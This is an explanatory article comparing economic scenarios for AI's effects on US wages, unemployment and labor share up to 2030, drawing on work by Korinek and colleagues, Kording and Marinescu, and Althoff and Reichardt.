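*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In these scenarios, AI can take over office and professional work but not physical work, so none of them reaches full automation. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, and some of the starting values come from data on how people use Claude.

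### What goes into a scenario

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of American workers, and AI can do some of their tasks. The model assumes AI does none of the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and cooks. Tasks are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5). The model uses five numbers to describe AI in 2030.

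| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which people actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker (the rest assists) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all human work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 1.4 percent, so the share nearly triples in three and a half years even in the modest scenario. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

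The last row adds new tasks for people, which Korinek and Suh left out. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half that rate until 2017. The modest scenario continues the more recent pattern, while the extreme scenario has no new tasks, unlike either period.

A sixth input is the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by one percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 in every scenario, and the average wage depends heavily on it.

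### Results for 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
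| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, wages in the model would grow by about 1.7 percent a year, so a cognitive wage 11.5 percent below that path is only slightly below its mid-2026 level. Other workers gain because demand for their work rises as the economy grows, and displaced office workers are slow to move into those jobs.

The average wage in the extreme scenario overstates how well workers do, because it counts only people who have jobs. Total labor income is 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers to keep their income where it would have been without AI, about as much as it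 spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

The public's expectations are closest to the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran each complete set of answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher and the average wage was 2.6 percent higher. Views varied widely, with about 30 percent of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49 percent expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

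### When the average wage falls

Suppose an insurer pays clerks $100 to process a batch of claims, and a machine could do it for $95. Automating the work saves only $5, but it moves $95 of spending from workers to machines. The effect on wages depends on whether the economy can supply the extra machines.

If investors supply any amount of capital at a fixed rental price, the machines' owners earn no more per machine than before, so the $5 must go to workers. Caselli and Manning (2019) showed that under this condition technical change can't lower the average wage. The wage collapses in Korinek and Suh's full automation runs are consistent with this result because the return on capital there climbs to 50 percent a year.

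If capital is scarce, firms bid up its price. That makes all machines more expensive, including those that people work alongside, and the higher cost comes out of wages. For small changes,

change in average wage ≈ (work done with AI × gain per task) − (capital share / labor share) × rise in the rental price of capital

The gain is in natural logarithms, so the substantial scenario's 57 percent becomes 0.45. Multiplying that by the 12 percent of work that AI does gives a first term of 5.4 percent. The rental price rises by 4.6 percent, and two thirds of that is 3.1 percent. Subtracting this from the first term leaves 2.3 percent, close to the 2.1 percent in the full simulation.

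Korinek and colleagues also derive a test for whether the average wage rises. The capital supply elasticity has to exceed

threshold ≈ [capital share − σ + part automated × ((1 − new tasks per automated task) / gain − (1 − σ))] / labor share

For the substantial scenario, this is [0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75/0.45 − 0.5)] / 0.6, or about 1.3. The formula doesn't include the amount of work done with AI, so to a first approximation, wider use of AI makes the wage change larger without altering its direction.

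The gain per task matters far more. If AI saved only about 10 percent on each task and nothing else in the substantial scenario changed, the threshold would rise from 1.3 to 8.6, well above the baseline elasticity of 3. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, in which the machine is just good enough to replace the worker and the economy gains little.

The simulations confirm that the sign can flip.

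| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 (baseline) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Capital stock, substantial | +9.3% | +13.8% | +15.7% | +18.2% |
| Capital stock, extreme | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |

The formula is unreliable for large changes. It gives a threshold elasticity just under 1 for the extreme scenario, yet the average wage is 9.2 percent lower at an elasticity of 1. Interpolating between the simulated values gives thresholds of roughly 1.5 for the substantial scenario and 1.7 for the extreme one.

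The baseline of 3 is half of a published long-run estimate, but Korinek and colleagues concede that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which is financed on world markets and can be completed in a year or two.

The investment this requires is a reason for doubt. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 13.8 percent larger means extra investment of almost half a year's GDP. That is about 14 percent of GDP a year from mid-2026, ten times what Americans were spending on AI data centers and equipment early that year. This comparison may overstate the investment needed, because the model has only one kind of capital. Chips wear out quickly and rent for more per dollar invested, so a smaller stock of them could add as much to output. Even so, a slightly lower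 average wage seems about as plausible as a slightly higher one if the rest of the substantial scenario comes true.

Workers do much worse under a less favorable mix of the same inputs. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's pace of AI with the extreme scenario's automation, slow rehiring and lack of new tasks, and set the capital supply elasticity at 1. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher, but labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the economy's gain.

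### How sticky wages turn pay cuts into unemployment

When AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, their wage would have to fall for firms to keep all of them. Employers rarely cut pay quickly, so in the model the cognitive wage closes only half of the gap to that lower level each year, and firms lay off the people whose work is worth less to them than the current wage.

Those people then struggle to find other work. In normal times, an hour an unemployed office worker spends looking for a job outside cognitive work is only 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent, on the reasoning that much of the group would be searching at once for jobs that don't exist yet. The table shows how the extreme scenario changes depending on how sticky wages are.

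| Part of the wage gap left after a year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fully flexible) | −42.2% | 2.6% | +1.6% |
| 50% (baseline) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +9.7% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% | +11.1% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | +11.9% |

With very sticky wages, cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn more than they would without AI, but nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work. The average wage is also highest in this case, even though GDP and employment are lowest, so wages alone could be a badly misleading measure of how workers are doing in 2030.

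Economists disagree on how sticky wages are. People who stay in their jobs rarely take pay cuts, which suggests stickiness near 90 percent, while displaced workers who find new jobs often accept 10 to 20 percent less pay. Korinek and colleagues choose 50 percent, arguing that employers do cut pay when a shock is large, visible and permanent.

### What the scenarios leave out

The most important omission from these projections is progress in robotics. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario because machines are assumed to do no more of that work than they do now. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason, so their results don't show whether wages later collapse.

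Households in the model don't decide how much to save, since the amount of capital adjusts to its price. Korinek and colleagues plan to link the return on capital to economic growth, which they expect could raise that return substantially. Under the wage equation above, a higher return would lower the average wage.

Other simplifications probably make the transition look too easy. In the model, office workers who become electricians immediately earn an electrician's full pay, and layoffs don't cause further layoffs by reducing spending. But the model may also understate the gains from innovation, because research speeds up very little and new ideas don't lead to better AI. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario.

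### When physical work is the bottleneck

One scenario is that AI automates all cognitive work while humans still do the physical work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, where people can work remotely, and a physical sector, where they must be present in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they demand a lot of thought.

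The intelligence and physical sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between their outputs. Adding intelligence therefore raises output by less and less if the physical sector stays the same, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. They treat the sectors differently because costs fall faster for AI than for robots. The price of generating text with AI halves roughly every six months, whereas the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

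Cheaper intelligence raises wages by making physical work more productive (the productivity effect), but it also lowers them as workers leave the intelligence sector and crowd into physical jobs (the displacement effect). In an interview with Penn Today, Marinescu compared this crowding to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars. In the baseline simulation, which holds both AI capital and physical capital fixed, wages rise and then fall because the productivity effect dominates early and the displacement effect dominates later.

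Wage gains could weaken when AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, a notice from Marinescu's school, Penn SP2, about a Business Insider article. The main text of the working paper doesn't give this figure. Solving its equations at the baseline settings shows the wage peaking when closer to 30 percent of cognitive tasks are automated, though the wage is almost the same at a third. The wage then falls by about a fifth from its peak, ending 7 percent above where it started.

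The number deserves little confidence because Kording and Marinescu say they set two of the model's weights "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". When they raise the physical sector's weight in output from 0.20 to 0.35, wages keep rising until intelligence tasks are fully automated. In *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the paper, Kording says the hump "isn't a prediction".

The decline also depends on holding capital fixed, as it did in Korinek and Suh's simplest case. If AI capital doubles every 6 or 24 months during a five-year automation phase, wages at the baseline elasticity of 0.6 rise and eventually level off, without ever falling. With unlimited AI, the same equations give a maximum wage of about seven times its level before automation. If AI capital doubles every 24 months and the elasticity between the sectors is 1.33, wages do fall for a while, because virtual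 services can then replace in-person ones.

A more robust result is that, under the paper's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is shrinking. Statisticians could track this share as a warning sign. A decline wouldn't prove that wages will fall, but a stable share would suggest that automation isn't lowering them.

These projections could fail if robots also improve quickly. A reader of Kording's post objects that robots may be limited mainly by their intelligence, in which case better AI would soon automate physical work as well. Kording and Marinescu accept that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labor, but they consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could add to the cost. Their answer depends on robot prices continuing to fall slowly, but much of the past decline came before AI could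 contribute much to it.

### When AI makes jobs easier

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives a much more optimistic projection. In its moderate scenario, AI raises average wages by 28 percent and reduces the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages by 24 percent.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers differ in five kinds of skill, learn on the job and can change occupations. AI can automate a task or make people faster at it, as in the Anthropic scenarios, but it can also simplify the task so that it requires less skill. Althoff and Reichardt base this simplification effect on experiments in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI. Simplification lets these workers compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills to do, which narrows pay gaps. Relative pay often falls most in the occupations that grow most,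 because more people can now do them.

Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone within each of their two groups has the same skills and earns the same wage. In their model, AI can therefore widen or narrow the wage gap between the groups but can't help a weaker worker catch up with a stronger one in the same group.

Simplification explains the narrower pay gaps, but the 28 percent average gain comes mainly from automation and from making people faster. That gain depends on the assumption that every worker adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, which they estimate from current use and are highest for less skilled workers, the average gain shrinks to 0.3 percent. The pay ratio still falls by 15 percent. In the substantial Anthropic scenario, by comparison, people use AI for only 40 percent of the work it can affect.
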